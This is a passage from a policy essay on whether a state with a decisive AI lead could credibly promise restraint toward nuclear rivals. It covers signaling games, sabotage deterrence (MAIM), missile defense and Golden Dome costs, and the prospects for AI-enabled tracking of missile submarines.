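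On these numbers, the declining state can accept a much stronger rival as long as its own missiles would make a war ruinous. An AI leader therefore has a reason to give up disarming capabilities even if it gives up nothing else.

Fearon mentions that a rising state may do better by transferring away or limiting the sources of its new strength, because that can save it from being attacked. He reads the old European practice of "compensation", in which a state that gained territory was expected to let the others make gains too, as an example of this. But such a limit calms a rival only if the rival can see it and the rising state cannot quickly reverse it.

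### Playing the promise out as a game

The states in Fearon's model have fixed goals. Patell and Guest think a real AI leader would be even harder to trust, because its gains from breaking the promise would grow with its power and its aims might change. New people would take office, and those already there might come to enjoy dominance.

Patell and Guest explore the problem with a simple game, adapted from models in which a state tries to prove that it will fight. In their game, State A, the future AI leader, tries to prove that it will hold back.

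1. A is either restrained or aggressive. A restrained A would gain nothing from dominating State B, while an aggressive A would gain an amount V. A knows which it is, and B knows only the odds. A sends a signal with a cost, m.
2. B sees the signal and either attacks or waits. An attack ends the game, and each side loses the cost of a war.
3. If B waits, A gains a decisive strategic advantage.
4. A either exploits the advantage, which costs B more than a war would have, or leaves it alone, and both sides enjoy the peace.

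B wants to attack A only if A is aggressive, so it wants to learn something about A's intentions from the signal. Whether B can do so depends on when A has to incur m.

Suppose A pays up front, perhaps by spending heavily on a research program that benefits both countries. By the fourth step the money is gone whatever A does, so it doesn't affect A's choice. An aggressive A gets V − m if it exploits its advantage and −m if it does not, and V − m is always better.

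B could still learn something from the payment if only a restrained government were willing to make it, but an aggressive one is willing to pay more. Suppose V is 100 and a war costs each side 10. (These figures are illustrative and do not come from Patell and Guest.) A restrained A will pay up to 10 to avoid the war, since that is all it saves. An aggressive A will pay up to 110, because peace saves it 10 and also gives it the chance to win 100. The restrained government would therefore refuse any sum that the aggressive one would refuse. Patell and Guest reach the same conclusion about costs that A pays in installments, such as the upkeep of a base, if A has to keep paying no matter what it does.

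If A instead incurs a penalty m only when it exploits its advantage, an aggressive A gains V − m by exploiting it and nothing by holding back, so it keeps its promise only if m is at least as large as V. Both kinds of government accept a penalty that large and leave B alone, so B is safe even though it still cannot tell which kind it is dealing with. A deposit that A gets back for good behavior must also be at least as large as V.

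The signal does expose an aggressive government in one unusual case, when the penalty exceeds V by at least the cost of a war and A would rather fight at once than leave its advantage unused, perhaps because B would catch up. A would then refuse to make the promise, and B would infer that A is aggressive.

Now suppose that the penalty is only 30. An aggressive A will break its promise, because it gains 100 and loses only 30, a net gain of 70. B must decide whether to attack without knowing whether A is aggressive. B loses 10 if it attacks. If it would lose 50 by being dominated, waiting is worse than attacking when the chance that A will exploit its advantage is above 10/50, or 20 percent.

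That calculation assumes the advantage will arrive. If B thinks the advantage has only an even chance of arriving, B's expected loss from waiting halves, and B attacks only if it puts the chance that A is aggressive above 40 percent. If B gives the advantage a 10 percent chance, its expected loss from waiting is at most 5, which is less than the cost of attacking, so B never attacks, even if it is certain that A is aggressive.

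| Chance, in B's view, that the advantage will arrive | B attacks if it puts the chance that A is aggressive above |
|---|---|
| 100% | 20% |
| 50% | 40% |
| 25% | 80% |
| 10% | never attacks |

B multiplies the chance that the technology will work by the chance that A will break its promise, so doubt about the technology reassures B as much as trust in A does. A Chinese admiral who persuades Beijing that submarine tracking will probably fail may do as much to prevent an attack as an American diplomat who persuades it that Washington will keep its word. This is why Patell and Guest hope that modest measures might be enough.

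There is some reason to doubt that the advantage will arrive. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) suggest in *Against racing to AGI* that a leader might need to be many steps ahead of its rivals to dominate them, and that a one-step lead might give it little advantage. They also judge that AI companies cannot yet prevent a capable foreign government from stealing their models. A rival that expects to steal the leader's best system has less reason to fear being left behind, so poor security at American companies may currently be making China feel safer. Better security would remove that reassurance, though it would make sense for many other reasons.

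Uncertainty helps only if B gives A the benefit of the doubt. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps treats uncertainty as the main danger. Governments that cannot tell how far a rival has advanced tend to assume the worst, so she thinks a fast race that everyone can observe might be safer than a slow one that they can't. A government that knows nothing about American progress and puts the chance of a disarming breakthrough at 90 percent is nearly as likely to attack as one that is certain of it.

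Openness can also make things worse if it reveals something alarming. Powell's example is Britain in the 1930s, whose leaders at first did not know how much Hitler wanted. As they learned more, they became surer that no concession they were willing to make would satisfy him. Showing a rival everything would therefore help a restrained leader and hurt an aggressive one. But it would also hurt a restrained leader whose engineers were close to a disarming capability, because the rival would no longer doubt the technology and might still doubt the leader's intentions.

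The penalty of 30 is also useful, although it does not restrain the aggressive government in the example. The game has only one kind of aggressive government, but real ones would vary in how much they wanted to dominate. Suppose B saw a 30 percent chance that A would gain by exploiting its advantage, but thought that half of those possible governments would gain less than 30. The penalty would deter those governments, leaving a 15 percent chance of exploitation, and B would wait. A leader therefore benefits from every increase in the penalty, even before it reaches V.

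Changes of government, however, make a promise of restraint harder to trust. Patell and Guest add to the game a chance that a restrained A turns aggressive before the advantage arrives. B then waits only if that chance is no greater than the cost of a war divided by the cost of being dominated, which in this example is again 20 percent. If each presidential election had a 10 percent chance of bringing in an administration that would exploit the advantage, the chance of getting at least one such administration would be 19 percent over two elections and 27 percent over three. A rival that trusted the current president completely could still decide to attack if it expected the advantage to last twelve years.

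Patell and Guest say that a change of leaders can undo even a promise backed by a penalty. In their own model, though, a penalty at least as large as the value of domination restrains an aggressive government whenever it comes to power. A change of leaders matters only if the penalty was too small to begin with, or if the new leaders value domination so much more than the old ones did that its value exceeds the penalty. Better technology could also raise the value of domination above the penalty. Whoever sets the penalty would have to guess how much a future government will value a kind of domination that no government has ever had.

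### Whether people believe assurances

The game cannot show how people respond to promises, so Patell and Guest turn to two recent works. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro's *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (2021) finds that a state's reassurances are more credible if it has a reputation for restraint. Takei's *International Reputation Costs and Assurances* (2025), which takes East Asia as a case, concludes from a survey experiment that the political damage from breaking one's word can make an assurance credible.

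These findings are a reason not to dismiss promises in ordinary diplomacy, but they are weaker evidence about a promise not to use a decisive advantage. A survey respondent loses nothing by trusting the wrong government, while a head of state could lose the country. Reputation restrains a state mainly because the state expects to need others' trust again.

Fearon uses the example of two gunslingers to explain why that expectation can fail. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both would rather live in peace than have a gunfight. There is no sheriff, so neither can trust the other to leave him alone. Expecting to meet many more times does not help, because a man who trusts wrongly may be dead before the next meeting. A nuclear state that lost its deterrent and then found the promise was false would be in much the same position, because even if it survived, it would have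 little left with which to punish the leader.

If a reputation for restraint does help, the United States would have to build it before gaining the advantage, and its record on arms agreements would affect that reputation. The ABM Treaty is the closest precedent for how rivals respond when Washington abandons such a promise.

### Threatening sabotage instead of trusting promises

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang would rather have B rely on its own ability to stop A. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. States would threaten to sabotage any rival project that looked like a bid for sole control of superintelligence, which Hendrycks and colleagues define as AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks. Covert interference would come first, and strikes on data centers only as a last resort. They think AI projects are so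 easy to sabotage that the great powers are already in this position. To keep it stable, they want governments to tell each other in advance how they would escalate, build data centers far from cities, and let rivals see some of what happens inside.

B makes this threat to keep A from reaching the third step of the game. B does not need to know whether A is restrained, and nobody has to find a penalty as large as V. The threat also covers a project whose owners might lose control of it, which no promise about intentions can do. The superweapons that Hendrycks and colleagues worry about include ones that would neutralize a nuclear deterrent.

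Those who doubt that a promise of restraint would hold point out that respectable people have contemplated preventive attacks. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed striking the Soviet Union to stop its rise, and in the early 1960s the American government seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program. Neither attack happened, and China tested its first bomb in 1964. These cases are good evidence that frightened governments consider attacking, and some evidence that they usually decide against it.

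In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and Khoja write that states cannot trust rivals not to use superintelligence against them. Patell and Guest object that this ignores the possibility of earning trust by showing restraint. The game supports Hendrycks and Khoja if B is convinced that the advantage is coming and that A would abuse it, because then only a penalty as large as V would keep B from attacking. If B doubts either, the game does not support such a categorical claim.

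A promise of restraint has to be more convincing if the rival can resort to sabotage instead of war. Suppose B could stop A's project through sabotage at a loss of 2, compared with a loss of 10 from war. If B was sure that A would otherwise gain the advantage, it would act whenever it thought the chance of A exploiting it was above 4 percent. Very few promises could reassure a rival that much. Even if B thought A had only a 10 percent chance of gaining the advantage, and so would never go to war, it would still turn to sabotage if it put the chance that A was aggressive above 40 percent. Restraint may therefore prevent war but not constant sabotage of the leader's data centers.

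Whether the threat of sabotage keeps the peace depends on how much each side can see of the other's programs. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro argued in *Known Unknowns* (2014) that most large, fast shifts in power come from military programs that a state chooses to start. If a rival can see the program, the threat of a preventive attack should deter the state from starting it, without a war. If the rival cannot see it, the state may be tempted to build in secret, and the rival may attack on a false suspicion. Their example is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. An AI project would fall in between, because a very large data center is easy to find but it is hard to tell what is being trained there.

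Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) made a related objection in an essay for RAND, whose main points Mazarr has since repeated. They doubted that either country could hit enough targets or would know when to strike. They also argued that a state that reached superintelligence before its rival attacked could use it to block the attack. If so, the threat of attack gives both sides a reason to hurry. They expected each government to watch the other's laboratories with something close to paranoia, and they feared "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror."

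Mazarr also thinks the comparison with the Cold War is backwards, because MAIM would have both sides stand ready to strike first as a matter of policy. Hendrycks and colleagues could answer that sabotaging a training run is not a nuclear attack, and that covert interference would usually be enough.

That answer depends on covert interference continuing to work. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think frontier projects may become much better defended, partly because AI can find and fix weaknesses in their software. If hacking and sabotage stopped working, the threat would depend on missile strikes. They imagine a government that wrongly believes its rival is training a dangerous system in a particular data center, perhaps because the rival has begun to hide its work. That government considers firing on the building to keep its threat credible.

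Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum raise two further problems. The threat deters only governments that believe in it, so all the relevant decision-makers have to accept that superintelligence is either very dangerous or decisive, and that others will act on that belief. And attacks on large data centers would not stop researchers from finding better algorithms or engineers from making better chips. With enough of both, a state might eventually push past the frontier without a giant data center. They therefore see deterrence as a way to slow AI temporarily, but still think it deserves study, especially if a catastrophe or a decisive advantage looks close.

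The leading state would still have to show restraint under MAIM, because the regime works only while each side's AI projects stay vulnerable. A leader that buried, scattered or effectively defended its data centers would escape the threat, much as a state with good missile defense escapes retaliation. So the leader would have to agree not to protect its most valuable technology, and its rival would have to believe that it had no hidden projects. Both would again face a commitment problem, this time over data centers.

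The regime would do even less to prevent a narrower breakthrough. Hendrycks and colleagues direct the threat of sabotage at bids for superintelligence, but a navy might learn to track submarines with a modest program that needed no giant data center. A rival that feared such a program would have little to sabotage, so it would have to hide its submarines better, build more missiles, or ask for a promise of restraint.

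## The case for keeping missile defense and counterforce

Many American strategists think promising restraint would be a mistake, even if a rival would believe the promise. They argue that a government should keep whatever could save its own citizens in a nuclear war, and that a lead in nuclear forces gives it more leverage in a crisis and reassures its allies. These arguments are much older than modern AI, but an AI breakthrough would make some of them stronger because it might offer protection that earlier technology could not.

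### Saving lives if deterrence fails

In a televised speech on March 23, 1983, President Ronald Reagan asked whether it would be better to save lives than to avenge them. He called on American scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete", and the research program that followed became the Strategic Defense Initiative. Reagan objected to mutual vulnerability on moral grounds, because a president who relied only on retaliation could respond to a Soviet attack by killing Russians but could not protect Americans from it.

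The strategist Keith Payne has spent much of his career making the practical case for counterforce and missile defense. In *Victory Is Possible* (1980), he and Colin Gray argued that counterforce strikes combined with civil defense and missile defense might hold American deaths to around 20 million, and that this would make American threats more believable. In *The Great American Gamble* (2008), he argued that deterrence works only if an opponent understands the threat, reasons about it much as Americans would, and values what Washington threatens to destroy. Nobody can guarantee this of every future leader of a nuclear state, so a country without defenses risks its population on assumptions about how foreign leaders think. The Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, adds that defenses also help before a war, because an attacker who cannot predict which missiles will get through has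 a harder decision to make.

The strength of this case depends heavily on how well damage limitation would work. If a nuclear war would kill 100 million Americans without damage limitation and 20 million with it, the capability would reduce expected deaths unless it made war more than five times as likely, and few critics claim an increase that large. If it would save only 10 million of the 100 million, an 11 percent rise in the likelihood of war would cancel the benefit.

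China's buildup supports Glaser and Fetter's doubt that damage limitation would work against it. China had around 260 warheads when they published their article in 2016 and now has more than twice as many. Their warning about escalation would apply even if AI made damage limitation effective. The Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026) similarly warns of early launches in a crisis. It also blames the American damage-limitation requirement for enlarging the American and Russian arsenals over several decades.

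The arithmetic also leaves out timing. A rival might react years before the program could protect anyone, and until then the leading state would face a higher risk of war without any of the protection. A capability that arrived suddenly would shorten this period, but the state would have to keep it secret beforehand, and a rival that discovered it late might panic more.

Reagan acknowledged part of this in the same speech, conceding that defenses paired with offensive weapons could look like preparation for aggression. He later offered to share the technology with Moscow. When he repeated the offer at the Reykjavik summit in 1986, Mikhail Gorbachev said he could not take it seriously because the Americans would not even share dairy equipment.

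### Threats from smaller arsenals

Payne's doubts about deterrence apply most strongly to a government about to fall. North Korea has perhaps fifty warheads, and its missiles can probably reach the American mainland. If Kim Jong Un believed that an invasion was about to end his rule and his life, the threat of retaliation would give him little more to lose. Defending against fifty warheads is also a far more modest goal than defending against thousands, and the United States has already placed 44 interceptors in Alaska and California for this purpose.

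China cannot ignore an American missile defense, even one built to stop North Korean missiles. If an American first strike destroyed 92 percent of China's roughly 620 warheads, about fifty would be left. A defense that could reliably stop North Korea's whole arsenal might be able to stop those too.

A leader could give up some abilities without giving up protection from North Korea. Pyongyang depends mainly on missiles carried by trucks and trains, so tracking Chinese and Russian submarines would do almost nothing to protect the United States from it. The ability to find mobile launchers is harder to limit to North Korea, because software that could spot one in the North Korean hills would also help in China, although it would have far more ground to search there. The North Korean threat therefore justifies a limited missile defense and some ability to hunt launchers, but not a network that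 tracks missile submarines across the oceans.

### Bargaining strength and the needs of allies

Schelling and Jervis treated a nuclear crisis as a contest of resolve. Matthew Kroenig, a political scientist at Georgetown University, accepts this and argues that the balance of forces affects resolve, because a state that would suffer less in a nuclear war can accept a higher risk of one and so hold out longer before backing down. He developed the argument in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (2013) and the book *The Logic of American Nuclear Strategy* (2018).

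Kroenig thinks the United States needs this advantage more than other countries do because it has promised to defend more than thirty allies. Russia would obviously retaliate for an attack on Moscow, but it is much less clear that an American president would risk Chicago to defend Tallinn or Seoul. A president who expected to lose two cities would be more likely to take that risk than one who expected to lose every city. If allies stopped believing the promise, some might build their own nuclear weapons.

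Kroenig tested whether nuclear superiority helps by examining twenty crises between nuclear states from 1945 to 2001. He broke them into pairs of opponents and recorded whether each state achieved its main goals, which gave him 52 observations. The state with more warheads succeeded a little over half the time, compared with roughly one time in six for the state with fewer. The relationship held when he controlled for conventional strength and each side's stakes.

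Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (2013) and in a 2017 book, *Nuclear Weapons and Coercive Diplomacy*. They studied about 200 threats from 1918 to 2001 in which one state demanded that another give something up or change its behavior. States with nuclear weapons got their way about a fifth of the time, and states without them about a third. Having a larger arsenal than the target did not bring more success. Sechser and Fuhrmann argue that targets don't believe a state would launch a nuclear attack over a modest demand, because the attack would bring it too much condemnation and risk of retaliation. In 1968 North Korea, which had no nuclear weapons, seized the American spy ship *Pueblo* and held its crew for eleven months despite the US nuclear arsenal.

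The two studies partly measure different things. Kroenig counts a state as successful when it defends what it already has, while Sechser and Fuhrmann look only at attempts to force a change. Both could be right if nuclear weapons are useful for resisting demands but of little use for making them. Kroenig's evidence is also thinner than his 52 observations suggest, because several of his pairs come from the same crisis, and a few recoded outcomes could change the result. David Logan showed in *The Nuclear Balance Is What States Make of It* (2022) that findings of this kind depend heavily on how a researcher measures superiority. Most studies count warheads, which, as Wohlstetter's bombers illustrate, can be a poor guide to what would survive an attack.

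Neither study includes many cases of a state that could disarm its opponent, as an AI breakthrough might allow. The United States came closest in the early 1960s. During the Berlin crisis of 1961, White House aides studied a surprise strike on the small Soviet long-range force. They thought it might work but could not rule out that some Soviet weapons would survive, and President Kennedy did not attempt it. A president with far better information might feel freer to act, so the historical record probably understates the bargaining power of a disarming capability, though it gives little reason to expect much from an ordinary lead in warheads.

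Glaser and Fetter doubted that damage limitation would add much to the protection Washington gives its Asian allies. American conventional forces, and the risk that any war with China could escalate, already provide most of that protection. The Cold War offers some support for their view. From the late 1960s until it ended, the United States could not protect its cities from Soviet missiles, yet NATO held together and West Germany and Japan joined the treaty that bars them from acquiring nuclear weapons. But allies can be hard to reassure. Denis Healey, Britain's defense secretary in the 1960s, said that it took only five percent credibility to deter the Russians but ninety-five percent to reassure the Europeans.

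### If the rival builds it anyway

A leading state that renounced a weapon might find that its rival had kept building it. Richard Nixon ended the American biological weapons program in 1969, and the Soviet Union signed the treaty banning such weapons in 1972. The Soviets then secretly expanded their own program into the largest ever, and Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the program in 1992.

A similar deception over submarines would be worse for the United States than for almost any other country, because submarines carry about 1,000 of the roughly 1,800 warheads it can deliver promptly. If China developed a way to track those submarines while Washington kept its promise, the promise would have left the United States without the most secure part of its deterrent.

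In that case, though, the United States would need a way to hide its submarines, which a network for finding Chinese ones would not provide. Since the Cold War, the Navy has run a program to learn how an enemy might detect its missile submarines, so that it can fix the weakness first. This is a strong argument against giving up research but a weak one against giving up the later stages, since a navy can study detection without laying sensors across the Pacific. A promise to give up only the later stages would be less credible, however, because a rival would find it very hard to tell the defensive research from preparation for an attack.

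A treaty might protect both sides, but Pimpale doubts that a leading state would sign one. He argues that only the lagging state would gain, and that arms control has worked only where it burdened both sides similarly. This is a serious obstacle if one country leads in everything. But a country that leads in AI may trail in shipbuilding or in mass-producing sensors, and then it cannot be sure of winning a race to make submarines easy to find. The United States, with so many of its warheads at sea, would have more to lose from that race than Russia, which also relies on missiles in silos and on trucks.

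Arms control treaties have not always required equal concessions, either. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. Moscow accepted the imbalance because it badly wanted American missiles out of Western Europe. A state lagging in an AI race could likewise make unequal concessions, such as cutting its own arsenal or accepting intrusive inspections. The leader would also gain if the treaty removed a reason for preventive war. Pimpale's objection is strongest against a treaty that requires a concession from the leader and whose only benefit is to reassure the rival.

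### Golden Dome and the price of a shield

The US government is moving away from restraint on missile defense. Until 2025, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Directs the Building of the Iron Dome* (2025), the United States limited its homeland defenses to staying ahead of "rogue" states and to accidental or unauthorized launches. On January 27, 2025, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to plan a much larger defense against missiles from "peer, near-peer, and rogue adversaries" (Federal Register, 2025), which includes Russia and China. The order also commits the United States to guaranteeing its own second strike. Trump soon renamed the project Golden Dome.

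In May 2025, Trump promised to finish Golden Dome within three years for $175 billion. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the program, has since raised the figure to $185 billion. The Pentagon had not published a design, so the Congressional Budget Office priced a system that would do roughly what Trump's order demands. *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (2026) estimates that this system would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years. According to NPR's *Trump's proposed 'Golden Dome' estimated to cost $1.2 trillion* (2026), Guetlein told lawmakers that outside groups simply multiply the cost of older systems.

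About 60 percent of CBO's total would pay for interceptors in orbit, meant to hit missiles in the first three to five minutes of flight. The satellites would have to fly low to reach their targets in time, so each would be out of range of the launch sites most of the time and would last only five years. CBO calculated that engaging ten missiles launched at nearly the same time would take 7,800 satellites at $22 million each, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost* (2026). Maintaining the constellation for 20 years would cost about $720 billion.

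In 1985, Paul Nitze, an arms control adviser to Reagan, proposed a test for such figures. A defense should be able to survive an attack, and it should be "cost-effective at the margin", meaning that adding defenses must be cheaper than adding the missiles to beat them. Otherwise, the other side will build more missiles. The Reagan administration adopted the test as policy.

CBO's space layer fails Nitze's test by a wide margin. It would cost about $72 billion for each missile it could engage at once. If one more missile and its silo cost Russia or China $200 million, roughly what the Pentagon expects to pay for each new Sentinel missile, the defender would spend about 360 times as much as the attacker. The comparison is rough because destroying a missile early also destroys all its warheads and decoys, and the surface-based layers might stop some of the missiles that the satellites missed.

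AI might improve the ratio. Pimpale expects AI to cut the cost of developing and building military hardware perhaps tenfold by the mid-2030s, while a lagging rival's costs stay the same. He imagines a $100,000 interceptor facing a $1 million missile, which would reverse the attacker's usual advantage. But even after a tenfold cut, a defender using the constellation that CBO describes would pay about 36 times as much as the attacker. For the shield to pass Nitze's test, AI would have to produce a better design, such as a much faster interceptor that could cover more ground from each satellite.

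Nitze's test assumes that the attacker fires a full salvo. The space layer's ability to engage ten missiles might matter against the few left after a first strike. But a single current Chinese missile submarine carries twelve, so one that escaped could overwhelm the layer. Golden Dome would therefore threaten China's deterrent mainly in combination with a breakthrough in finding submarines. CBO, as quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says*, expects that the system it analyzed could not fully counter a large Russian or Chinese attack. It calls the strategic consequences unclear because they depend on what an adversary believes the system can do.

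The project is still mostly a plan. The Missile Defense Agency has invited bids for up to $151 billion of work, and the Wall Street Journal reported that SpaceX was about to receive $2 billion for satellites that track missiles and aircraft, according to the American Institute of Physics. One contractor's chief executive complained that nobody in industry had seen the overall design. CNN reported in 2025 that the Pentagon had scheduled the first major test for the end of 2028.

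Money is the more immediate problem. Congress provided about $23 billion for Golden Dome in 2025 through reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass a budget bill without votes from the minority party. Six months later, lawmakers still had no detailed plan for spending it (Federal News Network, *Golden Dome got $23 billion*, 2026). For the 2027 fiscal year, the White House asked for $17.5 billion, with less than $400 million of it in the ordinary defense budget and the rest in another reconciliation bill (Defense One, *Trump's $18B Golden Dome request bets almost entirely on reconciliation*, 2026). In August, Guetlein warned that "there is no Golden Dome" unless Congress made the funding a priority (Novelly, 2026). In November, the Republican-led Senate Appropriations Committee slashed the request in its draft bill and said that relying on reconciliation threatened the program's success (Lawrence,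 *Appropriators slash Trump's $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill*, 2026).

The Democrats' victory in the November 2026 elections makes that route even less promising. Once Democrats control both houses in January 2027, Republicans will be unable to pass a reconciliation bill alone, and the administration will need Democratic votes for most of the money. Senator Jeff Merkley, the Oregon Democrat who requested CBO's estimate, calls the project a giveaway to defense contractors. House Democrats have attacked the overall size of the Republican defense bill. Congress could plausibly shrink Golden Dome to sensors and regional defenses, or underfund it.

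If Congress rejected the shield because of its price, Russia and China would be only slightly reassured, since cheaper interceptors or another election could bring it back. A government that said it was giving up the shield to preserve mutual vulnerability, and accepted a limit in a treaty, would give its rivals a commitment they could hold it to.

### Limited nuclear options

While the White House pursues a shield, the Pentagon's policy chief, Elbridge Colby, has been putting less weight on damage limitation. On August 5, 2026, he told a conference in Omaha that a review of American nuclear strategy will look for "rationally employable, limited options". These probably mean more tactical nuclear weapons, which have shorter ranges and smaller yields, according to the Arms Control Association's *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* (2026). NBC News reported the same day that the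 review would put less emphasis on strategic forces and the requirement to limit damage.

Colby said he worried less about a mass attack on the United States than about a regional war that escalated after someone used a nuclear weapon locally. He had explained why in a May speech, published as *The Logic of America's Defense Strategy* (2026). In a war near China or Russia, the enemy may care more about the outcome than Americans do. A threat of all-out nuclear war over such stakes is hard to believe, and Colby expects that political leaders would refuse to carry it out. He therefore wants smaller options that a president might actually use. *Not Imaginary* (Amato 2026) also argues that the United States has a real gap in deterrence and needs low-yield weapons to fill it.

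American governments have long refused Chinese requests to acknowledge that the two countries are vulnerable to each other. Colby came close to acknowledging it in Omaha. Because both countries have nuclear weapons, he said, "nobody's going to be in a position where they can absolutely dominate." Glaser and Fetter start from nearly the same premise, but Colby concludes from it that the United States needs more ways to fight a limited war.

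The Arms Control Association welcomes a retreat from damage limitation but opposes the new tactical weapons. It argues that nobody can count on a nuclear exchange staying small, and that fielding more such weapons without ruling out first use would signal a willingness to use them first. Colby and the head of Strategic Command, Admiral Richard Correll, said the United States was not changing its declared policy on when it would use nuclear weapons. Correll said the purpose was to make an adversary less likely to use a nuclear weapon.

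Beijing would be unwise to treat the review as a decision to forgo anything. Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment told Breaking Defense, for *Pentagon wants 'expanding options' for nuclear weapons, officials say* (2026), that the administration had put off the question of limiting damage from Russia and China at once. He did not expect it to give up the ability to limit damage from either country. The Pentagon will not publish the review. Congress has paid to reopen launch tubes on missile submarines and ordered plans for putting more warheads on the Minuteman III. An unnamed congressional staffer told NBC that the new emphasis was out of line with Trump's aims.

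Colby's limited restraint also depends on his belief that domination is impossible. If his successor could use AI to locate China's submarines, the reason for de-emphasizing damage limitation would disappear, and the warheads needed to act on that information would already be in service.

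## Whether AI could really disarm a nuclear rival

Colby's view that no state can dominate a nuclear-armed rival is partly a judgment about technology, and AI might prove it wrong. If it does, a leading state that promised restraint would be giving up more power over a nuclear rival than any state has had since the early Cold War.

Like Winter-Levy and Lalwani, Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, is confident in second strikes, at least for the missile submarines of China, Russia and the United States. Pimpale disagrees. He concedes that a disarming strike has been out of reach for decades, but he attributes this more to the cost of the equipment than to the laws of physics, and he expects AI to lower that cost. The dispute is therefore largely about how cheap the equipment could become and whether a rival could respond in time.

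### Silos are already easy targets

In *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), Lieber and Press calculated that better accuracy had made missile silos much easier to destroy. A land-based American warhead had about a 54 percent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 74 percent chance in 2017. For submarine-launched warheads, the chance rose from 9 percent to 80 percent. Halving the distance by which a warhead misses does as much against a hard target as making the warhead eight times as powerful. If American submarines had aimed two warheads at each of 100 silos, about 83 silos would have survived in 1985 and about four in 2017, assuming that the warheads' errors were independent.

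Better accuracy also allows smaller warheads. Lieber and Press modeled an attack on five North Korean nuclear sites and found that high-yield warheads exploding at ground level would kill two to three million people, many of them through fallout in South Korea. Very small bombs, exploding just high enough to avoid fallout, would kill around a hundred. Pimpale thinks precise, low-yield weapons could cut the deaths from a strike on a great power from millions to tens of thousands, a toll that governments have accepted in other wars.

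None of this required AI. A rival might still save its silo-based missiles by launching them on warning of an attack, but in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale expects the attacker to prevent this by firing from submarines near the rival's coast. Missiles on flattened trajectories could cover 2,000 kilometers in about ten minutes, and he estimates that leaders would need more than fifteen to assess the warning and order a launch. A state that cannot count on launching in time has to rely on its submarines and mobile launchers.

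### Finding submarines

An attacker has to find a submarine, recognize it, and track it until the strike. Stefanick explains why each step is hard.

Suppose a navy needs a time T to sweep an area once in parallel lines, and that its sensor never misses a submarine within range. One sweep would be enough to find a submarine that stayed still. A moving one may slip into water that the navy has already covered. If the search amounts to random encounters, the chance of finding the submarine by time t is

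1 − e^(−t/T).

The chance of finding a given submarine reaches 95 percent after three sweeps' worth of searching and 99 percent after about 4.6. If one sweep took ten days, the navy would need about 46 days to reach 99 percent, and it would have to keep tracking any other submarines it found in the meantime.

Cheap underwater drones would make this step much faster. A hundred times as many searchers would cut the 46 days to about 11 hours, but they would also raise more false alarms. Software listening to a noisy ocean decides thousands or millions of times an hour whether a sound is a submarine. At a million decisions an hour, with noise mistaken for a submarine only once in 100,000, it would still report ten nonexistent submarines an hour, in waters that might hold three real ones. Operators can reduce false alarms by making the software less sensitive, but then it misses faint targets.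 Drones can check one another's contacts, but communicating may reveal their positions.

False alarms also disrupt tracking. A tracking program joins successive contacts into the path of a submarine, and with enough false contacts it will draw paths for submarines that do not exist. Beyond a certain density of false alarms, Stefanick writes, tracking can fail even with unlimited computing power. This is the best reason to doubt that a software breakthrough alone could expose missile submarines, because no program can recover information that the sensors never collected. The existence of this limit does not show how close today's navies are to it, which depends on the water, the sensors and the submarine's behavior. Better sensors would let navies track submarines in conditions where they now fail.

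Following a submarine is harder than finding it. Passive sonar, which only listens, gives the direction of a sound but not its distance. The follower has to maneuver to work out the distance, so it needs to be faster than its target while staying quiet. American submarines could do this to Soviet ones during the Cold War, but Stefanick thinks they are very unlikely to regain that advantage over Russia or China. He also doubts that drones will have the endurance to follow submarines in the next decade or two.

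Geography favors the United States, whose submarines can patrol tens of millions of square kilometers of open ocean. Russia and China keep theirs in bastions, home waters guarded by aircraft, warships, mines and sensors. A bastion is a much smaller area to search, but the defender is also searching it for intruders. If both searches are random, the chance that the defender finds the intruder before the intruder finds a missile submarine equals the defender's detection rate divided by the sum of the two rates. A defender with three times the intruder's detection rate would find the intruder first 75 percent of the time. Even if the intruder found a missile submarine first, the submarine could lead it across a field of seabed sensors.

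Stefanick concludes that new technology will protect missile submarines more quickly and cheaply than it threatens them, and that they will remain reliable for at least 20 years. Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, examined the main technologies that might expose them and found that only AI applied to passive sonar can improve detection, and only gradually. The ocean may also be getting harder to search because, according to *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024), warming is shortening the range of acoustic detection in most areas.

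Others expect the ocean to become transparent. In *Transparent Oceans?*, a 2020 study from the Australian National University, Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues judged this likely or very likely by the 2050s, which is compatible with Stefanick's 20 years. According to Asia Times, David Stupples, an electronics engineer in London, expects networks of AI-guided sensors to do for the sea by the mid-2030s what radar did for the sky. But a witness told a UK Parliament committee that when NASA once combined several sensors to see everything down to the seabed, it did so only in a small area about 25 miles off a coast. He said nobody could do that across an entire ocean.

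Pimpale proposes searching for submarines from space. A large constellation of radar satellites would look for the faint surface wakes of moving submarines, and other satellites would use laser pulses to detect even stationary submarines down to about 200 meters. Drones would then follow any submarines the satellites found. In *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, Fetter and Sankaran (2024) also warn that new technologies could together allow persistent tracking of submarines, mobile launchers and bombers.

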